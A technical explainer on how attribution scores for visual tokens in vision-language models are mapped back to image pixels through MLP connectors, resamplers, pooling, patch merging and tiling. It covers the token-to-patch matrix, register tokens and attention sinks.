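# Mapping token attributions back to pixels through resamplers, pooling and image tiling

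## How an image becomes tokens in a language model

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces text, such as the answer to a question about a photograph. Its central component is a language model, which operates on a sequence of vectors called tokens. A text token represents a word or part of a word. Other components convert the image into visual tokens, which represent image content, and insert them into the same sequence. Attribution methods then estimate how important each visual token was for the answer. Mapping token attributions back to pixels means drawing those estimates on the image, which requires knowing which pixels each token represents.

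Researchers use the resulting maps to check which parts of an image an answer relies on (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, *Tracing the Evidence*, 2026) and to decide where a model should zoom in (Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, 2025). If a token is in the wrong place on the map, the zoom misses the object, and a person auditing the model attributes the answer to a part of the image that had little to do with it.

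### From pixels to an answer

*Vision Inference Former* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of vision encoder, connector and language model as the prevalent design. Software first resizes the image to dimensions the vision encoder accepts and cuts it into patches, small squares that often measure 14 pixels on a side. The vision encoder, a transformer like the language model, produces one feature vector per patch. It mixes information between patches, so the feature vector of a patch showing a wheel may also contain information about the rest of the car. The connector, a much smaller module, converts the patch features into visual tokens of the width the language model expects. The language model receives visual and text tokens as one sequence and generates its answer one token at a time.

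An encoder E turns the image I into features V = E(I), and a connector f turns these features into visual tokens Zᵛ = f(V). The language model then processes the joined sequence Z = [Zᵛ, Zᵗ], where Zᵗ holds the text tokens. Most of the difficulty in mapping visual tokens back to image locations comes from f.

Attention moves information between vectors in a transformer. The network computes a query from each vector that receives information, and a key and a value from each vector that supplies it. It takes the dot product of each query with every key, which is large where the two match, and converts the results into positive weights that add up to one. The output for each query is the average of the values under those weights. In matrix form this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of a key vector. A weight of 0.3 on a patch means that 30 percent of the average comes from that patch's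 value. In self-attention the queries, keys and values all come from the same set of vectors, as when patches exchange information in the encoder. In cross-attention the queries come from one set and the keys and values from another, so a few query vectors can collect information from several hundred patch features.

### Token scores

A token score is the importance an attribution method gives a visual token for a chosen output word. Yuan and colleagues define it more broadly, as a number reflecting how much each preceding token contributed to any generated token or stretch of tokens.

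Scores based on attention take the least computation. Zhang and colleagues take the weights with which the starting position of the answer attends to each visual token and average them over the attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention operation within a layer. Gradient methods measure how strongly the output responds to small changes in a token's vector. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant called integrated gradients and accumulates the responses over 50 steps. Projection onto the output vocabulary, also known as the logit lens, applies the language model's final word-predicting layer to a visual token's vector and uses the probability of a word such as "cat" as the score.

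The logit lens measures something different from the other two. It can show that a token encodes "cat" without showing that the answer used that information. In a standard language model, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so when the image precedes the question, the visual tokens contain no information about the question. The projection then depends on the image alone, as *Encoded but Unused* (2026) points out. The quality of the maps also varies between models. In *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026) give examples where the maps work less well on Qwen2.5-VL than on the older LLaVA. They attribute this to image information drifting from visual tokens into text tokens. That explanation is hard to accept as it stands, because text tokens that follow the image can copy information from the visual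 tokens but cannot change them.

Whatever the source of the attributions, the output is a list of numbers, one per visual token, with no spatial layout. Turning the list into a picture requires separate knowledge of the connector.

### The easy case: LLaVA-1.5

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li et al., 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, an open model that remains the standard subject for work on attribution because its geometry is simple. Its vision encoder, a version of CLIP, takes images of 336 by 336 pixels and divides them into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. This gives 336 / 14 = 24 patches per side and 24 × 24 = 576 in all. The connector is a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with two linear layers and a nonlinear function between them. It processes each patch feature separately with the same weights, so the 576 features become 576 visual tokens in the same order.

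The visual tokens are ordered row by row, starting from the top left. *Attention Prompting on Image for Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) numbers them so that the patch in row i and column j becomes token t = j + P(i − 1), where P is the number of patches in a row, here 24. Conversely, i is t/24 rounded up, so token 300 is in row 13 and, since 300 − 24 × 12 = 12, column 12. Its patch covers pixels 155 to 168 from the left and 169 to 182 from the top of the resized image.

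To draw a map, one arranges the 576 scores in a 24 by 24 grid and enlarges the grid to the size of the image. On a square photograph 1,008 pixels wide, each score covers a block of 42 by 42 pixels. Zhang and colleagues express the same step by using the identity matrix to relate visual tokens to patches, so token t corresponds only to patch t.

The encoder also produces a class token, a vector that summarises the image and has no position in it, which is not one of the 576 patch tokens. Counting it by mistake shifts the entire map sideways by one patch, with the end of each row wrapping round to the other edge. Neo and colleagues describe a pipeline that crops the image to a square before resizing it, so the grid covers only that square and the trimmed margins have no scores.

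Reshaping assumes that a token's content stays where its patch was, but the encoder mixes information between patches, which could have destroyed that correspondence. Neo and colleagues tested the assumption on 4,318 photographs containing a small object that the model could name. They replaced the visual tokens at the object's position and the adjacent ones, about 33 per image, with an average vector. The object disappeared from 72 percent of the descriptions that had mentioned it. Replacing a similar number of tokens chosen at random, or those ranked highest by integrated gradients, had less effect. When they replaced only the object's own tokens, about 13 on average, the object disappeared from 33 percent of the descriptions, which suggests that some of the information extended beyond the object's edge. The grid is therefore a fair guide to where information sits in LLaVA-1.5, to within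 about one patch.

### Three departures

Many connectors merge neighbouring patches. According to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), the connector in Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, concatenates the features of four adjacent patches and passes them through a two-layer MLP to produce one visual token. Attribution scores for these tokens still fit on a grid, but it is coarser than the patch grid, and a token's score does not separate the contributions of its four patches.

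A resampler uses a fixed set of learned vectors, called queries, to gather patch features by cross-attention. Each query yields one visual token, here called a query token, and these tokens replace the patches. The best-known designs are the Q-Former, from BLIP-2, and the Perceiver resampler, from Flamingo. Any query can draw on any patch, and the order of the queries is unrelated to the order of the patches, so arranging 64 query-token scores in an 8 by 8 grid would not produce a map of the image.

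Tiling splits an image before it reaches the encoder. The available CLIP encoders had a maximum resolution of 336 pixels, so to capture more detail, Liu and colleagues built a variant called LLaVA-1.5-HD that cuts the image into tiles and encodes each separately. It also adds the features of a thumbnail, a shrunken copy of the whole image, to supply context. Each tile has its own regular grid, but the same spot in the image appears in both a tile and the thumbnail, and the two tokens covering it may have quite different scores.

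### What current open models use

*Connector-S* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of connectors, separates plain mapping (a linear layer or an MLP) from two kinds of compression. Spatial compression, which includes pooling, concatenation and convolution, relies on the similarity of neighbouring patches. Semantic compression, which includes the Q-Former and the resampler, selects by content instead. The survey is about performance and efficiency, but its categories also predict how much location information survives. Mapping keeps one token per patch, and spatial compression, at least in its simple forms, keeps one per neighbourhood. A token produced by a learned query, as in the Q-Former and the resampler, may not correspond to a single patch or neighbourhood.

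Recent open models most often process an image whole, without tiling, and merge neighboring encoder outputs into fewer tokens. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that keeps its predecessor's merging MLP and accepts images at varying resolutions. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes resizing each image to fit a token budget, then pooling the encoder's output in small square blocks. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a new encoder trained for varying resolutions, with square blocks of its output merged before an MLP. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) explicitly contrasts its single resize, which preserves the image's proportions, with tiling plus a thumbnail. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) also rejects cropping and tiling, arguing that native resolution preserves both global structure and local detail.

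Across these models, the token count depends on the image, the model or both, so a script that hard-codes LLaVA's 24 by 24 grid will fail or, worse, draw a plausible but incorrect attribution map. An image of 896 by 896 pixels becomes 1,024 visual tokens in Qwen2.5-VL and 784 in Qwen3-VL, according to the formulas in *VTCBench* (2025).

Tiling is less common than it was but far from gone. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (Zhao, Dang and colleagues, 2026) traces it through the InternVL series of open models, from version 1.5 to 3.5. These models combine tiling with merging, which is applied to each tile. Newer projects have also adopted tiling, including *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) and the European Portuguese model *AMALIA-VL* (2026).

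Tiling may even come back. Fang, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLaVA-UHD v4* that the field was mistaken to converge on encoding the whole image at once. With the encoder, training data and number of visual tokens held equal, tiling scored higher in all four of their main comparisons, by an average of 0.5 to 1.7 points across eight benchmarks. On a test of reading text in images, the lead was 3.6 to 5.5 points. Fang and colleagues develop a tiling system themselves, so independent replication would be welcome, but the comparison looks careful and the lead on text is not small.

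Resamplers are found mainly in older models. Zhao and colleagues recount that the original Qwen-VL of 2023 had a cross-attention connector with a fixed number of output tokens, which its developers replaced with the merging MLP in the next version. The AMALIA-VL team tried several connectors, including a Q-Former, and got the best results from an MLP. Fang and colleagues ran the most systematic test, in five settings that differed in compression and in the amount of training data. The MLP scored higher than the resampler in all five. The gap was largest with mild compression (71.7 to 64.8) and smallest with strong compression and the most data (70.8 to 70.4). They think the MLP does better because merging has the spatial layout built in, whereas a resampler must learn it. If they are right, the built-in layout that improves the MLP's performance also makes its attribution scores easy to draw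 on the image.

Learned queries still appear in specialised work and in the attribution literature. *Resolution Meets Reduction* (2026), a study of report generation from three-dimensional radiology scans, compares them with grid-based connectors at matched token counts. Three of the four open models whose attention Zhang and colleagues mapped in 2025 (BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL) have learned-query connectors.

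One recent design, Gemma 4 12B Unified, drops the vision encoder. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) describes how the model merges raw patches into blocks of 48 by 48 pixels and projects each block straight into a visual token. Each token enters the language model with information only from its own block, so attributions are easier to map back to pixels than in LLaVA-1.5. Outsiders cannot do this mapping for closed models because they do not know the connector. *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026) notes, for example, that Google has not disclosed Gemini's architecture.

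## What it means for a visual token to have a place in the image

A token's score can be drawn on the image only if the token belongs to some part of the image. "Belongs" has at least three meanings, which can correspond to different parts of the same photograph, although the choice looks obvious in LLaVA-1.5, where token 300 comes from patch 300.

### Footprint, attention and influence

A token's footprint is the image area that the connector's design assigns to it. In LLaVA-1.5, this is a single patch, which can be identified without running the model.

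A token's place can also mean the patches that the encoder or resampler drew on to build it, as indicated by the token's attention weights. These weights change with the image.

In the remaining, causal sense, a token's place is the set of pixels that influence it. To find them, one changes some pixels, runs the model again and measures how much the token changes. Measuring the change in the answer instead may give a different result, because the language model may not use the token that changed.

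A token's footprint, its largest attention weight and its strongest influence can be in three different patches, as in this invented example. An image has three patches, showing sky, grass and a dog, and the token sits at the sky patch. In one attention layer, it gives a weight of 0.6 to the grass, 0.3 to the dog and 0.1 to the sky. The value vectors have lengths of 0.1 for the grass, 5 for the dog and 1 for the sky, so their contributions to the weighted average have lengths of 0.06, 1.5 and 0.1. The token's footprint is the sky, its largest attention weight is on the grass, and the dog influences it most if the weights stay fixed. A real layer also adds the token's own previous vector to the average, which pulls the influence back towards the footprint. Trained models do put large weights on value vectors close to zero, though, and this causes much of the trouble with attention maps.

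### The token-to-patch matrix

All three meanings fit into the same formula. With N visual tokens and M patches, the token-to-patch matrix W has N rows and M columns, and the entry Wᵢⱼ is the share of token i's score that goes to patch j. If a is the list of token scores, the patch map is

p = Wᵀa, that is, pⱼ = Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ aᵢ.

Methods differ in how they fill in W. If W is filled in by footprint, it is the identity matrix for LLaVA-1.5, so p = a. A token that merges four patches has a row with four entries of 1/4. Each row can instead contain attention weights or the measured influence of each patch on the token. These choices produce different maps from the same scores, and one cannot tell from the scores alone which map is right.

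The total of the map is Σⱼ pⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢ (Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ). If every row of W sums to 1, this equals the total of the token scores. No other W guarantees this for all possible scores, because when token i has a score of 1 and all others have 0, the total of the map is the sum of row i. Attention weights sum to 1, but only over everything the token attended to. If that included the encoder's class token, which has no position, dropping its column removes part of the score. Enlarging the map can also change the total. Copying each patch score into all 196 pixels of a 14 by 14 patch multiplies the total by 196 unless each copy is divided by 196. Checking that the total is conserved is a useful test of the code, but it does not show that the shares are correct.

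If all tokens have the same score, the map is proportional to the column sums of W, so a patch with a large column sum looks bright whatever the question. This is one reason some methods divide a map by the map for a generic prompt.

A more serious limit is that W restricts which maps are possible. If wᵢ is row i of W, the formula becomes p = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a_N w_N, so every map is a combination of the rows. The number of independent patterns is the rank of W, which cannot exceed the number of tokens. With 576 tokens and the identity matrix, any pattern on the grid is possible. With 32 query tokens over a 16 by 16 grid, there are at most 32 independent patterns across 256 patches, so at least 224 dimensions cannot be represented. A map that highlights a single patch exists only if some combination of the 32 rows is zero on the other 255 patches but not on that one.

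No attribution method can avoid this, because the method supplies only a. Smooth enlargement does not help either, since it adds pixels but no new patterns. New patterns require a different W, which can be obtained, for example, by shifting the image slightly and running the model again.

If all scores and shares are non-negative, the limit is tighter. A patch's fraction of the total cannot exceed the largest share that any one token gives it. For example, if no query token gives more than 5 percent of its score to the patch showing a wristwatch, that patch receives at most 5 percent of the total in every map, however much the answer depended on the watch.

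### Does token order map back to image coordinates?

Work on LLaVA-style models usually assumes, without discussion, that W is the identity. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) state the assumption explicitly in *Beyond Static Cropping*. Their method chooses a layer for each question and crops the image around the region the model attends to at that layer. They describe the relation between tokens and image as a "strict spatial isomorphism", in which the token sequence "maps reversibly" to image coordinates.

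A visual token's number indicates a place in the image in LLaVA-1.5, but not with a resampler. Their method also needs the token's content to come from that place. This is doubtful even before any connector acts, because the encoder mixes patches. Filling W with the measured influence of pixels on tokens would put entries well away from the diagonal.

*The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary* (2026) illustrates how much local detail can disappear. It tested whether five-character access codes on document pages could be recovered from the visual tokens alone. The correct code was among the top guesses in 21 of 24 cases with tokens from a Gemma 4 model that has no vision encoder, but never with tokens from Qwen3-VL, which has one. The two models differ in other ways, so the encoder may not account for the whole gap.

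The correspondence holds much better for objects, which are larger than characters. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) asked models for the bounding boxes of 2,248 objects in 1,720 photographs. They scored each model by how often its box overlapped the true one enough to meet a threshold, averaged over three thresholds. They then replaced selected visual tokens with an average vector, much as Neo and colleagues had done for object naming.

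| Tokens replaced in LLaVA-1.5-7B | Share of all tokens | Box score | Objects named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 35.3% | 58.1% |
| Object's own tokens | 8% | 5.9% | 19.4% |
| Object's tokens and one ring of neighbours | 14% | 0.7% | 11.3% |
| Highest integrated-gradients scores | 8% | 15.8% | 44.0% |
| Random tokens | 8% | 35.1% | 56.6% |

The footprint was better than integrated gradients at identifying the tokens that mattered. The result also held in InternVL3.5, despite its merging and tiling. Replacing the object's tokens in that model lowered the box score from 72.6 to 11.3 percent.

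Schaumlöffel and colleagues also separated a token's content from its position in the sequence. When they shuffled all the visual tokens of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the box score fell to 1.9 percent, while the share of objects named correctly rose slightly, to 62.4 percent. When they copied tokens from inside an object into the ring around it, the predicted box grew to match. The language model evidently infers location from token order, even when the tokens' content came from somewhere else, so the order is more than a convention for drawing maps. However, a token's position does not guarantee where its content originated.

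Tokens continue to mix inside the language model, though information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki warn that visual tokens may stop encoding their source patches as they pass through the model's layers, and add a training objective to keep the two aligned. Scores that depend on a token's vector in a deep layer are therefore harder to match to a place in the image than scores for tokens as they enter the model.

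### Registers

Some tokens lose most of their local content in the encoder. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) that about 2 percent of the patch tokens in DINOv2, a large vision encoder, had output vectors roughly ten times as long as the others. These tokens came from patches that closely resembled their neighbours, often in plain background. The long vectors appeared only in the larger versions of the encoder, and only after about a third of training.

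Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on single tokens to find out what the long vectors contained. The models recovered an ordinary token's position in the grid 41.7 percent of the time and a long token's position 22.8 percent of the time. Long tokens worked better for classifying the whole image. On a dataset of aircraft types, one long token gave 79.1 percent accuracy, compared with 17.1 percent for one ordinary token. They concluded that the encoder uses redundant patches to store information about the entire image.

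They addressed this by adding a few extra input tokens, called registers, which correspond to no patch and which the software discards at the end. In encoders trained with registers, the long vectors disappeared from the patch tokens. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes an alternative that imitates registers by editing the neurons responsible for the long vectors. Many papers now also call the long patch tokens themselves register tokens.

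Neo and colleagues tested whether the language model in LLaVA-1.5 relies on register tokens to recognise objects. If it did, grid maps would be badly misleading, because a bright patch of sky could stand for the aircraft below it. Replacing the register tokens, about three per image, removed the object from only 5 percent of the descriptions that had mentioned it, far fewer than replacing the object's own tokens. In the bounding-box experiment, replacing the register tokens left the score at 35.1 percent.

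Long tokens can help answer questions about the image as a whole. In *To Sink or Not to Sink*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) fed LLaVA-1.5-7B either the long tokens alone or all the others. The long tokens alone gave strong results on questions that required an overall understanding of simple images, while removing them improved results on questions about local detail. For photographs of cats, the words they decoded from these tokens were mostly about cats. A high score on such a token may therefore be justified when the question is, for example, what kind of scene a photograph shows, but drawing the score on the token's own patch puts it in the wrong place.

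### Visual attention sinks

A visual attention sink is a visual token that receives a large attention weight regardless of the word the model is processing. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that the vectors of these tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B had extreme values at two coordinates, 1415 and 2533. The token that opens every text sequence, a known attention sink in language models, has extreme values at the same two coordinates.

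This let them detect sinks without looking at the attention. They divided the larger of the two coordinates' absolute values by the root mean square of the whole vector, and counted the token as a sink if the result was at least 20. In 100 samples from MME, a benchmark of questions about images, the measure split the highly attended visual tokens into two clear groups.

Kang and colleagues then blocked text tokens from attending to the sinks and tested the model on POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether particular objects are present in an image. Performance hardly changed, but it dropped markedly when they blocked the same number of random visual tokens. The sinks also added much less to the text tokens' vectors than other visual tokens did.

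The comparison with random tokens is uneven because Kang and colleagues drew a new random set at each layer, a limitation they acknowledge. Across all layers, the random condition probably affected far more of the image than the sink condition, which tends to hit the same few tokens. Kang and colleagues also point out that forcing attention weights to zero puts the model in a state unlike those it was trained on.

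On the Pascal VOC dataset, 90.5 percent of sinks were in the background, compared with 82.9 percent of all visual tokens. On COCO, the figures were 93.7 and 90.5 percent. Most of a typical photograph is background, so location hardly distinguishes a sink from any other token.

The problem persists in current models. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, examined ten of them on V\*, a benchmark of questions about small objects in large images. They counted a token as a sink if it lay outside the target object and received at least 100 times the attention it would get under an even spread. In seven of the ten models, sinks received between 24 and 81 percent of all attention on the image at the layer where they were strongest. In Qwen3-VL-8B, about four tokens out of 3,300 received 66 percent, so a map drawn from that layer would show little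 more than those four tokens.

Zhang, Martin and colleagues created sinks artificially in four models by giving eight randomly chosen image tokens the key vector of the language model's main text sink. These eight tokens then received between 91 and 97 percent of the attention on the image. A token can therefore receive a large attention weight for reasons unrelated to the pixels under it.

In the same four models, the natural sinks received 29 to 77 percent of the attention on the image but supplied only 3 to 16 percent of the length of the attention output, because their value vectors were tiny. Gemma 4 is an exception. Most of its layers attend only to a window of recent tokens, which is too short to reach from the question back to the text sink. Its image sinks have value vectors of ordinary size and dominate the output of those layers.

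Researchers disagree about where sinks come from. Luo and colleagues found that the encoder's long tokens each received 1.13 percent of the attention in LLaVA, against 0.15 percent for an ordinary visual token, and that they were distinct from the sinks that arise in the language model. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports instead that the language model largely ignores the encoder's long tokens, and that the language model's own sinks are nearly identical from one image to the next, even before the first layer. The comparison by Zhang, Martin and colleagues suggests that the language model is the main cause. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share a vision encoder, yet sinks received 2 percent of the image attention in InternVL3-8B and 24 percent in InternVL3.5-8B. The dispute matters less for mapping, because a sink contains either a summary of the whole image or almost nothing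 specific to it, and in both cases its score should not be assigned to its patch.

### Objects still show up on the grid

Grid maps are still worth using because they locate objects well. *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) observes that the average attention map of LLaVA-1.5-7B is sparse and noisy. The researchers looked for individual heads that attend strongly to the image and whose attention forms compact clusters. They selected these heads using 1,000 samples and no box annotations. By combining the maps of three heads, they found the correct box for 86.5 percent of the descriptions in the validation set of RefCOCO, a standard test of locating objects from text. Shikra-7B, a model trained specifically to output boxes, scored 87.0 percent. The three heads could not have done this well if the encoder had scrambled the correspondence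 between tokens and patches.

The choice of layer matters as much as the choice of head. On V\*, the target boxes cover 0.3 to 0.4 percent of the image tokens, so a token picked at random would almost never land in one. Zhang, Martin and colleagues found that in Qwen3-VL-8B, the most-attended token lay in the box for 80 percent of the images at the best layer and for none at the layer with the strongest sinks. Picking the best layer after seeing the results inflates the higher figure somewhat, but far too little to explain the gap. In Pixtral-12B, the most-attended token did not lie in the box at any layer, because a single sink received the most attention at every layer.

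Middle layers generally work best. *SAGE* (2026) reports that early and final layers attend to nearly the same regions whatever the prompt, while attention in the middle layers changes with it. Zhu, Hu and colleagues find that the useful layers are deeper for harder questions. Although they describe a strict isomorphism, they also correct the raw map. They subtract the attention the image receives without the question and set negative results to zero, which suppresses sinks.

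An attention map also depends on which token position the attention comes from. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, blocked attention connections in LLaVA-1.5-13B and measured the drop in the probability of the correct answer. Blocking attention to the image from the final position, where the answer begins, had little effect on most tasks. Blocking it from the question's tokens in the lowest layers cut the probability by about 60 percent on average. Most of the image information thus reaches the answer through the question's tokens, and a map of attention from the final position misses most of this route. In those lowest layers, most of the effect came from patches outside the objects relevant to the question. The objects' own patches became important only in later layers.

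Removing sinks can make a large practical difference. Zhang, Martin and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B zoom in on the most-attended region when it became uncertain. The crop missed the target in 78 percent of cases with the raw map, but in only 10 percent after they edited the sinks' keys so that they no longer drew attention. Deleting the brightest tokens is a poor substitute. In InternVL3-8B, which has almost no sinks, 85 percent of the tokens above the 100-fold threshold lay inside the target box, so deleting them would erase the object the map should show.

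## Pooling and merging on a fixed grid

Most open models newer than LLaVA-1.5 merge small square blocks of patches to reduce computation, using the same blocks for every image. At the largest size that *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes, about 1,344 pixels a side, the encoder produces 96 × 96 = 9,216 patch features, and merging blocks of 3 by 3 leaves 1,024 tokens. Each token still covers a square at a known position, but it is less certain where inside the square its score belongs.

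### Three ways to merge a block

Average pooling replaces the feature vectors of a block of patches with their mean, and a linear layer converts the mean to the language model's input width. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes this design in Gemma 3, an open model from Google that pools blocks of 4 by 4 patches.

The Qwen models instead concatenate the four vectors in a block. Zhao and colleagues list the same 2 by 2 merging MLP for every version from Qwen2-VL to Qwen3-VL. *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) describes a similar connector and justifies it on the grounds that adjacent patches are redundant.

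InternVL uses pixel unshuffle, which moves the features of each k by k block of patches into the channels. A grid of h by w positions with d numbers each becomes a grid of h/k by w/k positions with k²d numbers each. The numbers don't change, so this is the same as concatenating the features in each block, except that their order may differ. In InternVL3.5, the operation reduces a 32 by 32 grid to 16 by 16, as *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) describes, and an MLP follows. Many papers call this step "pixel shuffle", which strictly means the reverse operation.

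| Model | Patch side (pixels) | Patches per block | Operation | Footprint (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 14 | 1 | none | 14 × 14 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 14 | 2 × 2 | concatenation | 28 × 28 |
| InternVL3.5 | 14 | 2 × 2 | pixel unshuffle | 28 × 28 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 14 | 2 × 2 | pixel unshuffle | 28 × 28 |
| Qwen3-VL | 16 | 2 × 2 | concatenation | 32 × 32 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 14 | 3 × 3 | pixel unshuffle | 42 × 42 |
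| Gemma 4 (versions with an encoder) | 16 | 3 × 3 | pooling | 48 × 48 |
| Gemma 3 | 14 | 4 × 4 | average pooling | 56 × 56 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 14 | 2 × 2, twice | concatenation | 56 × 56 |

The Qwen sizes in the table come from *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (2026). MiniCPM-V 4.6, a small open model, merges once inside the encoder and again after it, according to *A Modern Multimodal Assistant on a 6 GB 2011 GPU* (2026). Blocks may keep growing. *Rethinking Sequence Compression with Test-time Regression* (2026) cites long contexts and agents that look at many images as reasons for the move to 3 by 3 blocks.

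A model can also use two block sizes in the same image. *InternVL3.5* (2025) describes a Flash variant in which a router can cut a tile's 256 tokens to 64, depending on the tile's content. Each token then covers a block either 28 or 56 pixels wide. To map tokens back to pixels, a script has to record which tiles the router reduced to 64 tokens.

The footprints are in pixels of the resized image, so they must be converted again to map them onto the original. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* describes how images are resized for its model. The software multiplies the token budget by 48² to get a target area, scales the image to that area and rounds each side down to a multiple of 48. With a budget of 280 tokens, a photograph of 1,200 by 900 pixels becomes 912 by 672, which is 19 by 14 blocks, or 266 tokens. Each token covers about 63 by 64 pixels of the photograph. With the smallest budget, 70,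 the same photograph yields 63 tokens of about 133 by 129 pixels. Width and height need separate scale factors because the software rounds them separately.

### The matrix for equal blocks

Number the rows and columns of patches from 0. The patch in row r and column c belongs to the token in row ⌊r/k⌋ and column ⌊c/k⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. Filled in by footprint, the token-to-patch matrix is

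Wᵢⱼ = 1/k² if patch j lies in the block of token i, and 0 otherwise.

Every row sums to 1, so the map keeps the total of the scores, and every column sums to 1/k², so equal scores give an even map. The matrix for two successive merges is the product of their matrices. In MiniCPM-V 4.6, an image of 448 by 448 pixels has 1,024 patches, which become 256 vectors and then 64 tokens, so the nonzero entries of the combined matrix are 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16.

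Average pooling justifies the equal shares in the sense that all four patch features have the same gradient. Let s be the quantity to explain, such as the log-probability of the word "cat", and let g be the gradient of s with respect to the pooled vector z = (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄)/4. The gradient with respect to each patch feature is then g/4, so the same small change to any of the four features has the same effect on s.

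Patches with equal sensitivity can still contribute unequally to the token's score. Some methods multiply the gradient g by the token's vector z, which gives the score g·z, the sum of the four terms g·vⱼ/4. If the four products g·vⱼ are 8, 0, 0 and 0, the score is 2 and all of it comes from one patch, whereas equal division would give each patch 0.5. This difference can be large when a block contains one of the encoder's long register vectors, which may outweigh its three neighbours in the mean.

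### Recovering the shares inside a block

After concatenation, even the sensitivities can differ. One can split the weight matrix A of the MLP's first layer into four parts, one for each position in the block:

A[v₁; v₂; v₃; v₄] = A₁v₁ + A₂v₂ + A₃v₃ + A₄v₄.

Average pooling followed by a linear layer is the special case in which all four parts are equal. Training can make them unequal, so the top-left patch, for example, may count more in some features and less in others. The nonlinear function after the first layer also lets one patch's effect depend on the other three. Splitting a token's attribution equally among its four patches is therefore only a convention for Qwen and InternVL, though a reasonable one where the patches look alike.

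Gradients taken before the merge can replace the convention. If h is the gradient at the output of the MLP's first layer, the gradient for the patch in position m is A_mᵀh, which generally differs between positions. One computes the gradient of the chosen output word with respect to the merger's input, then takes the size of gradient times feature for each patch. Dividing the four sizes by their sum gives four entries of W. The row still sums to 1, so the token's score is redistributed only within its own block.

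Some models require measuring attributions at other points besides the last merger's input. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes DeepStack, which injects visual tokens from several layers of the encoder into several layers of the language model. These extra tokens come from mergers that also group patches 2 by 2, according to *PixelPrune* (2026), so their footprint is the same. A gradient measured only at the last merger misses the other routes, so one has to add up the contributions from all of them. In MiniCPM-V 4.6, the first merge comes after layer 6 of a 27-layer encoder, so single patches no longer exist at the encoder's output and one has to go back to layer 6 to find them.

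Even when a score is divided correctly among patches, each share belongs to a position in the encoder's grid, where content from different patches has already mixed. *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that in 28 of the 32 layers of Qwen2.5-VL's encoder, patches exchange information only within windows of 112 by 112 pixels, an area of 4 by 4 visual tokens. In the other four layers, they exchange it across the whole image. Pre-merge gradients can therefore divide a score among four patches, but they don't guarantee that the pixels under the patch with the largest share were responsible.

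### Windows that overlap

Average pooling can also shrink a grid by a factor that is not a whole number. *DeCo* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a connector made of adaptive average pooling, a standard PyTorch function, followed by linear layers. The user chooses the output size, and the function computes the pooling windows. When P patches are reduced to Q cells along one axis, cell i averages the patches from iP/Q (rounded down) up to but not including (i + 1)P/Q (rounded up).

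From 24 patches to 16 cells, P/Q is 1.5, and the windows are patches 0–1, 1–2, 3–4, 4–5 and so on. Patches 1 and 4 each fall in two windows. The corner of W for one axis shows the consequence:

| | Patch 0 | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 | Patch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cell 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cell 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
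| Cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Column sum | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

If all tokens have a score of 1, the map along this axis is 1/2, 1, 1/2, repeated eight times. In two dimensions the column sums multiply, so patches receive 1/4, 1/2 or 1. Every third row and column is bright, and the patches where they cross are four times as bright as the dimmest. The stripes reflect how the connector works, since patch 1 enters two averages, but they are not evidence about the image, because they appear in the same places for every picture and question.

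To remove them, one divides each patch by its coverage, the column sum of W:

p′ⱼ = (Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ aᵢ) / (Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ).

Each patch now has the average score of the tokens that cover it, and equal token scores give an even map. The total has grown, from 256 to 576 when every score is 1, so the map must be multiplied by 256/576 = 4/9 to restore it. Along one axis, the corrected shares of cell 0 are 2/3 for patch 0 and 1/3 for patch 1, the same as if the cell were 1.5 patches wide. Stretching the 16 by 16 grid over the image gives the same patch averages, so this cruder method happens to be correct here. The stripes appear only if one builds W from the true windows or takes gradients before the pooling. With other ratios, the corrected rows may have unequal sums, and rescaling then preserves the map's total but not each token's total.

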